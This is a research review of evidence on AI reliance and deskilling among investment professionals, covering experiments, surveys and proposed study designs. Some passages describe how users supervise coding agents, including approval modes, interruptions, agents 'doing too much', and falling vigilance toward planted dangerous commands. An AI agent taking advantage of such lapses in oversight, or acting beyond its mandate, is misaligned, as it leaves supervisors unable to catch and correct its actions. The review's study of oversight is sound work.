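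The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and chance could explain the difference in skipping. The reading experiment also tested people beforehand and found larger gaps in both solving and skipping. Together, the results are good evidence that people do worse immediately after losing AI, and somewhat weaker evidence that they give up more often.

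In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, which never had AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so differences between the people who chose each approach may explain much of this gap, rather than any protective effect of asking for hints. The 37 people who had access but said they did not use it solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, even though both groups had worked without AI.

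These adults had probably learned fractions many years earlier, and a session of about 15 minutes is unlikely to have erased that knowledge. A better explanation is that the comparison group had just practised on similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many people with AI had skipped that practice. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. That would be closer to a period of adjustment than to a lost skill. The researchers tested people only right after removing the assistant, so the effect might disappear within an hour or grow with daily use.

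The result does not appear in every experiment. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle study, people who had been using an assistant did about as well on a puzzle without it as people who had never had one. Analysts also have stronger reasons to persist than participants whose pay did not depend on their answers. An analyst who skips a difficult question about a company may have to explain why to a client. But she can give up less obviously, for example by publishing a number close to the consensus instead of finishing her own calculation. A firm that only counted her published forecasts would not notice this.

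### A withdrawal test for investment professionals

None of these studies measured investment professionals' unaided skill before and after they used a tool. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that the same gap exists for AI use in general. Usage records show what people do with AI but not whether they become more capable without it, while experiments that measure this cover narrower groups and settings. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their ability, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

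Several investment banks could do this together when they introduce a new tool for reading company filings and forecasting earnings:

1. Recruit experienced analysts who learned the work without AI, and new analysts who have not yet learned it.
2. Test everyone without AI. Each analyst reads 20 filings from unfamiliar companies, in each of which the researchers have planted one serious problem, and forecasts the companies' earnings.
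3. Within each group, randomly choose half the teams to receive the tool now and half to receive it a year later. Block other AI tools for the same tasks where possible, and keep records of how each analyst uses the new one.
4. After a year, remove the tool for three weeks. Test everyone on new filings of similar difficulty on the first day and again at the end, and pay them for accuracy.

If the experienced analysts who had the tool have fallen behind those who waited, and are still behind after three weeks without it, they have lost skill. If the new analysts with the tool have improved less over the year than the new analysts without it, the tool has kept them from learning some of the skill.

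The planted problems make the test much more precise than investment returns would, because the researchers know the right answers. If analysts working alone find 70% of the problems, a fall to 64% would be as large in percentage points as the endoscopists'. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the researchers would need about 490 independent results in each half. One analyst's results are not independent, since some analysts are better than others. If the correlation between any two of her results is 0.1, her 20 filings provide about as much information as seven independent results. Each half would then need about 70 analysts to reach two standard errors, and about 140 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Testing experienced and new analysts separately would bring the total to about 560 people, although using their first test scores to adjust for ability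 would reduce this number.

The banks would have to give up some of the tool's benefits for a year, but many firms introduce software in stages anyway. If the banks staggered the removals, colleagues who still had the tool could cover the analysts' companies during the three weeks without it, so that clients would not be worse off.

A larger difficulty is finding people who have not already used AI. Experienced analysts may have lost some skill before the first test, in which case the study would underestimate their total loss. New analysts may have used chat assistants throughout university. The researchers could ask about earlier use but could not undo its effects. They could reduce the problem by testing a task that most analysts still do by hand because their existing tools do it badly.

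A year may also be too short. The accountants had used their software for more than a decade, and a skill that someone practised for 20 years may fade slowly. To measure the effects in the third or fifth year, the banks would need to keep a few teams without the tool for longer. Otherwise they would have no comparison group once every team had it.

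## Does reliance rise with years of use?

The main studies of investment professionals do not answer this question, because they do not track how the same people's reliance changes as they use a tool for longer. The FactSet study covers less than a year after Mercury's launch, and its data do not show which analysts used it. The hedge fund study by Sheng and colleagues tracks how generative AI spread across firms, not whether individual managers relied on it more each year. The German bankers spent about ten minutes with their model.

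The closest evidence comes from other professions. Software developers gave a coding agent more freedom as they gained experience with it, but they also interrupted it more often. Auditors who were accustomed to highly directive software knew less when working without it than auditors who were accustomed to less directive software. Both findings are relevant to investment work, but neither isolates the effect of time spent using a tool.

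### Developers who approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to study how users' supervision of it changes with practice. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, such as editing a file or running a program. They could switch to full automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they disliked what it was doing.

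| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

As users get used to the agent, they use automatic approval more but also interrupt more often, which suggests that they may be checking at a different point rather than checking less. In a task of 20 steps with one mistake, a new user might approve 19 steps and refuse the faulty one, while an experienced user might let the agent run and interrupt it when she notices the mistake. Both catch the error, but only the experienced user's records contain an interruption. Anthropic favours this explanation and adds that experienced users may also be better at judging when to step in.

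The change of method could account for the whole rise in interruptions. If users interrupted 1% of turns when they approved each step and 21% when approval was automatic (both invented figures), moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, even if users became no more watchful.

Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of oversight. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. If new and experienced users had the same mix of reasons, new users interrupted to give context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%. Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, and the records do not show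 how many of those turns contained a mistake the user should have stopped.

Even the "experienced" users had held their accounts for no more than about five months, because the figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and Anthropic published them the following February. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a person had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. Anthropic acknowledges that others may have taken a while to change the default setting.

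An analyst could change how she supervises an agent in a similar way. In her first month, she might check every figure it copies from a filing. A year later, she might let it build the whole earnings model and stop it only when a profit margin looks wrong. This works if she can see mistakes before they do damage. Faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it, but a poor assumption about a bank's loan losses can look reasonable for a year. In Anthropic's wider sample of agents' actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but mistakes would be harder to correct with an agent that places trades.

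### Auditors after years with restrictive software

Large accounting firms use audit support systems, software that leads auditors through the firm's procedures. Some are restrictive, giving strong guidance and leaving little room to depart from it. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, tested what long-term users knew without this help by asking auditors from three major international firms to list the main business risks facing clients in an industry they knew. Auditors whose usual system gave them little decision support listed more of the relevant risks.

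Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, report that participants averaged about six years of experience, and that those from firms with restrictive systems did much worse on the task. The task resembles investment work. An analyst who covers retailers should be able to name the main threats to a retailer's profits without a template, since the template may leave one out.

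But the three firms differed in more than their software. A firm with a restrictive system may hire different people, train them differently or give them narrower jobs. It may also have chosen the system because its staff needed more guidance. Testing more auditors at the same firms would not solve this problem, because the study would still compare only three firms. Dowling and colleagues called the study exploratory and its evidence preliminary.

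Two other studies that Arnold and colleagues describe make the software a more plausible cause. Stuart and Prawitt compared auditors from two firms, one with much more formalised procedures than the other. They did equally well on two simple tasks, but auditors from the more formalised firm did worse on two complex ones. If that firm had just hired weaker auditors, they might have done worse on the simple tasks too, unless those tasks were too easy to show a difference. McCall and colleagues studied novices who learned a task with or without a knowledge management system. Those with the system did better than the others while they had it and worse once the researchers took it away.

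These studies provide moderate evidence that directive software leaves auditors with less knowledge. They do not show that the knowledge gap widens with each year of use, because nobody tested the same auditors in their second year and again in their sixth. Auditors who went straight from university to a firm that uses this software may have had the gap from the start, because they never learned to identify risks unaided.

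The effect of long use may also depend on a tool's design. In three-day training sessions with 67 novice accountants, Arnold and colleagues found that participants organised their knowledge more like experts when the software arranged information as experts do or gave explanations automatically. Two analysts who have used their tools for the same number of years could therefore have learned different amounts from them.

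### Long runs of success and visible failures

How well a tool has performed may affect reliance more than how long someone has used it. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, note that operators sometimes rely too much on automation because it worked properly for an extended period before its first failure. On this account, an analyst would be most at risk of relying too much on a tool after a long run of correct output, whether that run took three months or three years.

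*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two laboratory experiments on how the effects of an aid depend on its degree of automation and on the operator's experience with it. Participants supervised an automated process and dealt with its faults. A failure of the aid changed their behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did. Reliance could therefore build up slowly and drop suddenly, a pattern that an average over many users would hide.

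If a tool makes an obvious error once in 200 uses and an analyst uses it ten times a week, she has an 18% chance of seeing at least one error in her first four weeks and a 92% chance within 50 weeks. Nearly all long-term users would then have seen the tool fail, which could make them more cautious than new users. If the error rate is one in 2,000, only 22% would see an error within 50 weeks, so people who use more reliable tools get fewer reminders to check them.

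Checking can also decline within a single session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic tested its own product and used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. The decline may reflect tiredness or habit that disappears by the next morning, so it is not evidence that people become less careful over years. Researchers who compare new and long-term users should therefore test them at the same point in a working session.

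### Years in the profession are not years with the tool

Rosbach and colleagues grouped 28 pathology experts by years in the field, from less than five to more than 15, and had them estimate tumour cells with an AI's help. Those with more professional experience relied on the AI less. But the researchers had built the AI system for the study, so even the most experienced experts were new to it. The result therefore doesn't show whether reliance rises with years of using a tool.

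The confidence results are another reason to separate years of practice from years with a tool. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident when working with it relied on it more. Years of practice might therefore lower an analyst's reliance by raising her confidence in her own work, while years with a tool might increase it by raising her confidence in the work she does with the tool.

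In an investment firm, experience with a tool is hard to separate from experience in the job. When a bank introduces a tool for everyone on the same day, all its existing analysts will have used it for the same length of time, whether they have worked for three years or 30. Anyone who joins later straight from university has less of both kinds of experience. Comparing long-term users with recent ones therefore partly compares senior staff with junior staff.

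This can reverse the apparent effect of tenure. In the following invented example, every analyst's rate of accepting a tool's advice rises by 5 percentage points each year, but senior analysts start at a lower rate.

| | Advice accepted at first | Years with the tool | Advice accepted now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 40% | 3 | 55% |
| Junior analysts | 70% | 1 | 75% |

Everyone's acceptance of advice has risen, but a researcher who looked only at the last two columns would conclude that it falls by 10 points with each year of use. Adjusting for years in the profession could correct this error if the bank also hired experienced analysts from firms without the tool. Otherwise, seniority and tenure are too closely correlated for the adjustment to work.

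### Why tenure is hard to isolate

Following a tool's users for several years seems an obvious solution, but the people who dislike a tool tend to stop using it. Suppose 100 analysts start using a tool. Fifty of them accept 70% of its advice and the other 50 accept 40%, so the average is 55%. After two years, 40 of the first 50 and 20 of the sceptics remain. If none of them has changed, the new average is:

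(40 × 70% + 20 × 40%) / 60 = 60%

Average acceptance has risen by 5 points only because more sceptics than enthusiasts quit. The 60 analysts who stayed already averaged 60% at the start. Researchers can avoid mistaking this change for growing reliance by comparing each analyst's acceptance rate with her own earlier rate. But analysts may also quit because their view of the tool has changed. If those who rely on it less after a bad error then stop using it, data from the remaining analysts will understate how often reliance falls.

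New users can change the average as well. Anthropic's February study found that the longest stretches of work by Claude Code almost doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then shortened somewhat. Anthropic says one possible reason for the decline is that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. An average across all Codex users in June therefore describes a very different group from the one in January.

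Tools also improve. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled among Anthropic's staff, and the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. By December the staff had four more months of practice, but they also had a better tool that needed less correction. Researchers can allow for this by comparing people on the same date, when everyone has the same version.

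The tasks people give these tools also change. According to Johnston and colleagues, the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in 2026. It is harder to approve every step of a long task, so people may supervise less closely because their tasks are longer. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

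Each of these problems has a standard remedy, but the remedies conflict. To deal with people who quit, researchers give each person her own starting level, called a person effect. To deal with better tools and other changes that affect everyone, they give each date its own level, called a date effect. They then try to estimate c, the change in reliance for each extra year of use:

reliance = person effect + date effect + c × tenure

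But tenure is today's date minus the date on which the person adopted the tool, so:

c × tenure = c × today's date − c × adoption date

Today's date is the same for everyone, so the date effects can absorb the first term on the right. Each person's adoption date is fixed, so the person effects can absorb the second. This leaves no variation from which to estimate c.

Two invented analysts show what this means. One adopted a tool in January 2022 and the other in January 2024.

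| Advice accepted | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in January 2022 | 65% | 70% |
| Adopted in January 2024 | 55% | 60% |

At least three explanations fit these figures exactly:

- **Use increases reliance.** Both analysts started at 50% and have gained 5 points with each year of use.
- **Use has no effect.** The tool's improvement adds 5 points a year for everyone, and the earlier adopter was always 10 points keener.
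- **Use reduces reliance.** Each year of use takes away 5 points, but the tool's improvement adds 10, and the earlier adopter was always 20 points keener.

Adding thousands of analysts and another decade of data would not help, because the same three explanations would still fit. Researchers can still detect whether the effect of use changes from year to year. For example, they might find that its effect on reliance is 8 points higher in the first year than in the second. But this could mean that reliance rose 8 points and then stayed the same, or that it rose 4 points and then fell 4.

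Counting sessions instead of years avoids the arithmetic problem, since two people who start on the same day can complete different numbers of sessions. But people choose how often to use a tool, and an analyst who already relies on it heavily will complete more sessions. A link between sessions and reliance may therefore exist because reliance increases use, not because use increases reliance.

Researchers can also leave out the date effects if they assume that only tenure changed. That assumption might be reasonable for a simple calculator over six months. For an AI tool over three years, they would have to assume that the tool's quality, the firm's rules and the difficulty of forecasting all stayed the same.

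### A study that could isolate tenure

Random start dates solve the main problem, which is that early adopters may be keener on a tool than late adopters. If a bank draws lots to decide which teams receive the tool first, the two groups should be equally keen on average. Researchers can then compare groups that have used the tool for different lengths of time on the same date, without estimating a separate starting level of reliance for each person.

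| Teams' tool tenure | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access from the start of year 1 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Access from the start of year 2 | None | 1 year | 2 years |
| Access from the start of year 3 | None | None | 1 year |

At the end of the third year, all the analysts face the same market and use the same tool, but have used it for one, two or three years. If those with three years of use rely on it more than those with one, length of use is the most likely reason. If people stop using the tool, researchers should still count them in their original group. Otherwise the sceptics would disappear from the results, as in the earlier example.

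The bank should also keep the tool's version fixed. If the tool improves during the study, analysts who began with a weak early version might remain suspicious of it, while later groups form a better first impression. A bank is unlikely to use outdated software for three years, but it could limit the freeze to a narrow task, such as forecasting the next quarter's revenue. It could also save the tool's forecasts for a set of practice cases and reuse both in every year's tests, so that the quality of the advice stays the same.

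For a random sample of forecasts, analysts would enter their own estimate before seeing the tool's. The researchers could then calculate the weight of advice each year and compare it with the best weight. Asking for a first estimate every time would give analysts more practice than they normally get, which might prevent the loss of skill the study is meant to detect.

Many investment judgements have no single right answer, such as which of two sensible methods to use when valuing a company. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a way to measure reliance in such cases. Fifty professional analysts, none of them recruited as investment specialists, worked on a statistical problem with Claude Code. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the analysts assessed a fictional advice programme for farms and made four decisions about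 method, each with two reasonable options. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour and did not tell the participants.

Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%, because its preference was random. People were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% − 14%). When participants had already stated a preference, they switched in 60% of cases if the agent disagreed with them and in 6% if it agreed. These results come from one task, so they do not show how the agent's influence changes over time, but a bank could repeat the test every year. It would need about 325 independent decisions in each group it compared for a rise from 86% to 91% to equal two standard errors.

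Heavier reliance could still be justified, so the study also needs planted errors. Researchers would insert a wrong figure into perhaps one in 50 of the tool's outputs and reveal it before the analyst published anything. If they planted errors much more often, analysts would learn to expect them and check more than usual.

The bank could start with 100 analysts in each group. If 15% leave their jobs each year, about 61 in each group will remain after three years. If each remaining analyst reviews 16 outputs with planted errors during the third year, and the correlation between any two of an analyst's results is 0.1, each group will provide about as much information as 390 independent results. That would give the researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of errors caught. If one output in 50 contains a planted error, each analyst would review 800 outputs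 that year, or about 16 a week.

Finally, the analysts would do some tasks without the tool, starting with a test before anyone receives it. The withdrawal test described earlier compares people with and without a tool after one year, while this design would show whether the loss continues to grow. Because the tests give people practice, the researchers could test a random half of each group every six months and the rest only at the beginning and end.

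The measures would help to distinguish several ways in which long-term users might differ from recent ones.

| What happens with longer use | Response to the tool's advice | Planted errors caught | Unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts learn when to trust the tool | They follow good advice more and bad advice less | As many or more | Unchanged or better |
| Analysts become complacent | They follow good and bad advice more | Fewer | Unchanged |
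| Analysts lose skill | They may follow both more, because their own estimates are worse | Often fewer | Worse |
| Analysts lose faith in the tool | They follow good and bad advice less | As many or more | Unchanged or better |

Some problems would remain. Analysts waiting for access may use a chat assistant at home, and those who have the tool may share its forecasts or teach colleagues their habits. Assigning whole offices instead of individual teams would reduce this sharing, but the study would need more offices. The groups would also begin in different market conditions, and people who first use a tool in a crisis may treat it differently for years. Repeating the study at several banks with different start dates would help separate that effect from the effect of longer use.

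The bank has to start measuring how well its analysts forecast before it gives the tool to everyone, because it cannot collect that baseline afterward. It can buy better software or add planted errors later.

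## What investment professionals report in surveys

Without withdrawal tests on investment professionals, most claims that their judgement is weakening rest on what people say. In surveys, many analysts, advisers and investors report that AI has changed their work, and many call over-reliance a risk. But the people who worry about over-reliance may not be the ones who rely on AI too much. Several of the surveys' sponsors sell AI tools or advice.

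### Analysts who use AI a little

Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokerages and publish research for investors. Three academics, Christ, Kim and Yip, surveyed 190 of these analysts at 140 firms. They first reported the survey in a 2024 paper, so the answers concern much weaker tools than today's. They described it again in *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (2025), an article in a journal published by Capco, a consultancy for financial firms.

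Christ and colleagues report that 58% of analysts in this survey used AI at least "a little". Xue and colleagues cite the survey as finding that 58% were reluctant to use generative AI in their research, but the figure is not evidence that most analysts avoided it. Use was light, averaging 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). If the other 42% all answered 1, the users averaged about 2.3.

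Only 17 of the 190 analysts (9%) named more accurate estimates or forecasts as a benefit of AI, while 63 named a lighter workload or lower costs. Many of the analysts who did not name accuracy did not use AI, and those who did mostly had it summarise text or collect data. Fewer than 3% of respondents said AI was being used primarily to develop independent forecasts. AI may also have improved some analysts' forecasts without their noticing, since an analyst whose average error fell from 20 cents to 19 would be unlikely to notice the change.

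The most common concern, shared by 55%, was that AI might be inaccurate or biased. Analysts who act on this concern will check AI's output more carefully, which should protect them from over-reliance. But the survey's list of challenges did not include over-reliance or lost skill, only a space for other answers, so it cannot show how many analysts worried about either.

### Advisers and their clients' money

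Advisers are less comfortable with AI handling clients' money than with it doing administrative work. GBST (2026), which supplies technology to wealth managers, worked with the consultancy the lang cat to survey 178 UK advisers about AI agents. In the survey, 80% were comfortable with an agent collating data for clients' annual reviews, 53% with it switching and rebalancing investments, and 43% with it handling pension transfers.

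GBST reported that 62% of UK advisers surveyed in April 2026 were comfortable with having agentic AI in their platform, but only after they had read a description of it (*62% of UK advisers comfortable with AI in platforms*). That figure combines those who were "very comfortable" with those who were "a little comfortable". Nearly a third of advisers could not say what agentic AI does. GBST sells agentic AI, so it benefits from evidence that advisers want it.

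One adviser said that AI feels risky at first, then comfortable, and "you end up wondering how you would get on without it". This resembles growing dependency and fits the prediction that people rely on a tool more the longer they have used it, but it is one person's comment, and the adviser might manage well without AI.

Where advisers work also seems to matter. Financial Planning's *Most advisors see AI in investing as a risk* surveyed 250 advisers about tools that make investment decisions or rebalance portfolios without human review. At registered investment advisers, which are often independent firms, 74% said they would be uncomfortable using such tools. At banks and large brokerages, 69% said they would be comfortable. Even if each group had only 50 advisers, the gap would be more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Advisers at large firms may be used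 to head office choosing their clients' portfolios, in which case handing that choice to software would change less for them.

The same survey found that 65% of advisers saw AI that guides investment decisions as a moderate or significant risk to their organisations. They may have been thinking as much about lawsuits or data leaks as about a decline in advisers' own judgement.

M&G's *Advice in an age of abundant information* reports that 61% of 150 UK advisers surveyed in February 2026 named over-reliance on AI at the expense of human judgement as the biggest risk. The question covered AI in both investing and financial advice, so some advisers may have been thinking of clients who follow a chatbot instead of paying for advice. Advisers have a commercial reason to stress the value of human judgement, and so does M&G, an investment manager that uses the article to tell advisers how to present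 AI to their clients.

### Investors who skip the earnings call

The most specific sign of changed behaviour comes from a survey of institutional investors, such as fund managers and pension funds, by Brunswick Group, a corporate communications adviser. Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026) reports that 46% said they were more likely to skip companies' earnings calls and read AI-generated summaries instead. About four in ten said they trusted AI summaries of financial content as much as sell-side analysts' summaries.

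Investors who skip a call have only the summary to go on. If a chief executive avoids a question about a lost customer and the summary leaves out the exchange, they have no reason to look for the problem. They also get less practice at noticing when managers avoid questions. But an investor who follows 60 companies could never listen to every call, and a summary is better than nothing for calls the investor would have missed anyway. The survey does not separate those calls from the ones investors have stopped joining. Investors' trust in the summaries may also be justified if they are as accurate as the analysts' summaries.

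Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions* reports another survey of institutional investors, in which 45% were concerned about over-reliance on AI and 67% about incorrect outputs. Yet 67% said AI had improved their firm's investment performance over the previous year, and only 3% said it had made performance worse. One year is too short to separate a tool's effect from luck. Before costs, one investor's gain relative to the market is another's loss, so AI cannot help everyone beat the market. Sheng and colleagues found higher returns at hedge funds that appeared to rely on generative AI, but no clear benefit at other investment companies. Investors who credit AI with lucky results may rely on it more than its record justifies.

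### How many professionals use AI

In UK wealth management and financial advice, estimates of AI use range from 13% of firms to about 75% of advisers, partly because surveys measure different things. The lower figure comes from an FCA survey of around 400 wealth management firms, as reported by the law firm A&O Shearman. The higher figure comes from M&G, which asked advisers about any AI-enabled tool they used in their work, including software that takes meeting notes. Employees may also consult ChatGPT every day even if their firm has never bought an AI tool.

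Surveys of asset managers show that AI use is widespread but mostly limited. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 managers worldwide in February and March 2026. Wealth Professional's *Most asset managers are using AI* reports that 55% had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, mostly in a supporting role. Acuity Analytics surveyed 80 senior people at asset managers and found that only 5% of firms had fully integrated AI and 19% did not use it, according to FinTech Global's *Nearly a fifth of asset managers yet to use AI*. Use will probably keep growing, since 91% of the managers in Mercer's survey planned to increase it within a year, according to Corporate Adviser's *AI more integrated than ever into asset management investment approach*.

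The lang cat's annual survey is more useful for tracking change because it repeats the question. MoneyAge's *AI use by advice professionals doubles in past year* reports that the share of UK advice professionals using AI at work rose from 29% to 60%. A greater willingness to admit to using AI is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because if 60% had already been using it a year earlier, more than half of them would have had to deny it. The rise shows that more people use AI, but not whether those who already used it rely on it more.

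Regulators mostly ask about firms rather than the people who work in them. For example, the Bank of England and the FCA's voluntary 2026 survey asked how firms develop, deploy and use AI, according to Burges Salmon (2026), a law firm. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 responses. A firm can accurately list every AI system it runs without knowing whether its analysts could do their work without them.

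### Warnings about lost judgement

Some of the clearest warnings come from people who build or promote AI tools. *Goldman Sachs partner unveils 'real danger' in working with AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports a warning from Chris Churchman, who runs Marquee, the bank's digital platform for institutional clients. He said on the bank's podcast in August 2026 that people who hand their reasoning to AI risk "cognitive atrophy". He compared this to people losing the ability to find their way over long distances or recite whole books from memory. These examples show that skills can disappear, but not that losing them does harm, since most people are better off with maps and printed books.

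HotNews.ro's *Un important bancher explică paradoxul cu care se confruntă Wall Street* reports Churchman's view that junior traders learn by responding to clients' requests for prices while experienced traders supervise them. Much of what they learn has never been written down. Goldman could automate the work, but Churchman doubts that it would then have senior traders who fully understood what they were doing. He added that the bank had not yet worked out how to manage this change.

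Churchman builds AI products for Goldman and says he wants them to strengthen human reasoning. A warning about badly designed AI helps promote products that claim to avoid the problem. His admission that the bank has no solution is more persuasive because it does not help sell anything. Still, he offered no measurements of traders' skill.

Automation raises a concern about junior staff because entry-level work trains the people who do it as well as getting a job done, as the financial technology publication Tearsheet puts it. A firm that automates this work may not notice that it has also removed the training. It would then have too few experienced people years later, when it needs them.

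Practitioners disagree about how serious this is. In CFA Institute's *How AI is changing entry-level jobs and training in the investment industry* (2025), Jim Pyke of TCB Advisors asks whether people absorb experience as well when they have not had to work hard for it. Zap Cheng of the technology company FIS says that training new staff to use AI has taken some time from other subjects, such as project management. But Maxim Tambling, who runs talent management at the fund company Vanguard, expects AI to free time for learning, and Vanguard intends to give its staff more learning time. Tambling's view depends on firms using the saved time for training, but they could instead use it to do more work or employ fewer people.

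In a separate article, CFA Institute (2026) argued that analysts need strong foundational knowledge to use AI well. The institute has an interest in the matter because it sells courses and professional qualifications, and its exams test this kind of knowledge. The argument is plausible, however, because an analyst who does not know how a bank accounts for bad loans will struggle to spot a mistake in an AI's description of them.

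Executives outside investment report similar worries. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed more than 70 senior executives worldwide in June 2026. Half said critical skills were eroding in their organisations, but only one company in ten had a plan to deal with it, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?*. With 70 respondents, the true share of similar executives who see skills eroding could plausibly be from 38% to 62%. The executives gave their impressions of other people's skills, and BCG sells advice on managing staff.

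Burges Salmon also reports that a global survey of financial services identified "collective forgetting", in which people forget how to intervene manually when needed, as a key risk. Like the other warnings, this describes a possibility. The accounting firm whose staff forgot routine tasks is better evidence that such forgetting happens.

### Confidence and critical thinking

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers in more detail about how they think when they use AI. The participants gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs, and those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Microsoft sells AI assistants and had little to gain from this result, which makes it more credible. But the researchers did not specifically recruit investment professionals, and they did not observe the participants' work.

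The result is a correlation, so it does not show that confidence in AI made people think less. The cause could run the other way, because someone who rarely checks an AI's answers will find few mistakes and become more confident in it. The type of task could also produce the whole pattern, as in this invented example of 100 occasions when analysts used AI.

| Task | Occasions when confident in the AI | Occasions when not confident | Share of occasions with critical thinking |
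|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting charts | 40 | 10 | 10%, whether confident or not |
| Valuing companies | 10 | 40 | 90%, whether confident or not |

The analysts thought critically on 13 of the 50 occasions when they were confident (26%) and on 37 of the 50 when they were not (74%). This difference arose because they were more confident about easy work, which needed less thought. Within either task, confidence had no effect. Researchers can adjust for the kind of task, but two tasks of the same kind can still differ in difficulty.

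Participants also rated their own confidence and critical thinking. An analyst who reviews AI output quickly because she knows what to look for may not think of this as critical thinking. Another may read every line slowly, miss the one wrong figure and still report a great deal of critical thinking. Researchers could test whether confidence in a tool causes people to check less by randomly assigning analysts to see either its good results or its mistakes, then counting how many planted errors each group caught.

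### Why self-reports can err in both directions

People may fail to notice how much they rely on a tool. In an experiment described earlier, participants' ratings of their own reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed an AI's advice. People may also fail to notice that they have lost a skill. An analyst who has not adjusted a company's accounts by hand for three years may sincerely but wrongly report that she still can.

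Others may hide their use. CFA Institute's *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins* (2026) reports that a Kellogg School of Management study found professionals under-used AI when their supervisors could see them using it, even when it improved their accuracy. The same concern about appearances could lead people to understate their use in a survey, especially one run by their employer. One analyst told Christ and colleagues that soon after he visited ChatGPT's website, his boss emailed to ask how he had used it. The boss may only have wanted ideas, since some firms look for heavy users to learn from them, but an employee could easily take the email as a warning.

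People who answer for a whole firm may instead have an incentive to exaggerate its use of AI, because clients and investors may expect the firm to use it. A chief executive might overstate AI use in the same survey in which an analyst at the firm conceals hers. Christ and colleagues note that in 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with claiming to use AI when they did not.

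Respondents may also repeat a common worry. Tilo describes a survey of employees in which 66% feared that AI would erode their writing skills and 66% their creativity. An adviser may pick over-reliance from a list of risks because this kind of fear is familiar, even if she has never seen over-reliance at work. The wording can add to this effect, since few advisers would describe over-reliance "at the expense of human judgement" as harmless.

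A survey could understate how much analysts use AI if some of them conceal it, and overstate how much AI worries them if the worry is fashionable. These errors affect different answers, so they do not cancel out.

Asking managers about their staff avoids some of these problems, because a manager may see a weakness that a junior analyst cannot see in herself. In March, CFA Institute's *Finance Skills Pulse Survey* (2026) asked 1,350 finance professionals at manager level or above in Britain, the United States and Canada about working with or hiring people new to finance. But managers who expect AI to weaken junior staff may blame it for mistakes that beginners have always made.

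Survey questions about specific recent events are less prone to error than questions about attitudes. Researchers could ask an analyst whether she opened the original filing behind the last AI summary she used, and when she last made a forecast without AI. A bank could then compare a sample of the answers with its software records to see whether its analysts tend to overstate or understate their reliance.

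## Tests of ways to keep judgement independent

A firm that wants its analysts to keep thinking for themselves can change how a tool presents its advice, what the firm rewards, or how it tests its staff. Researchers have tried several of these safeguards, mostly in short experiments with people recruited online. Some helped people reject bad advice but usually had drawbacks, and reducing over-reliance does not necessarily preserve skill.

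### Deciding before seeing the advice

An analyst who writes down a forecast of $2.00 before her tool shows $2.40 has a reason to ask why the two differ. Researchers call designs that require this first step cognitive forcing because they interrupt the habit of accepting an answer at once.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three quarters of the time. Under the first design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Under the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and under the third, they had to click a button to see it. A comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

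| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
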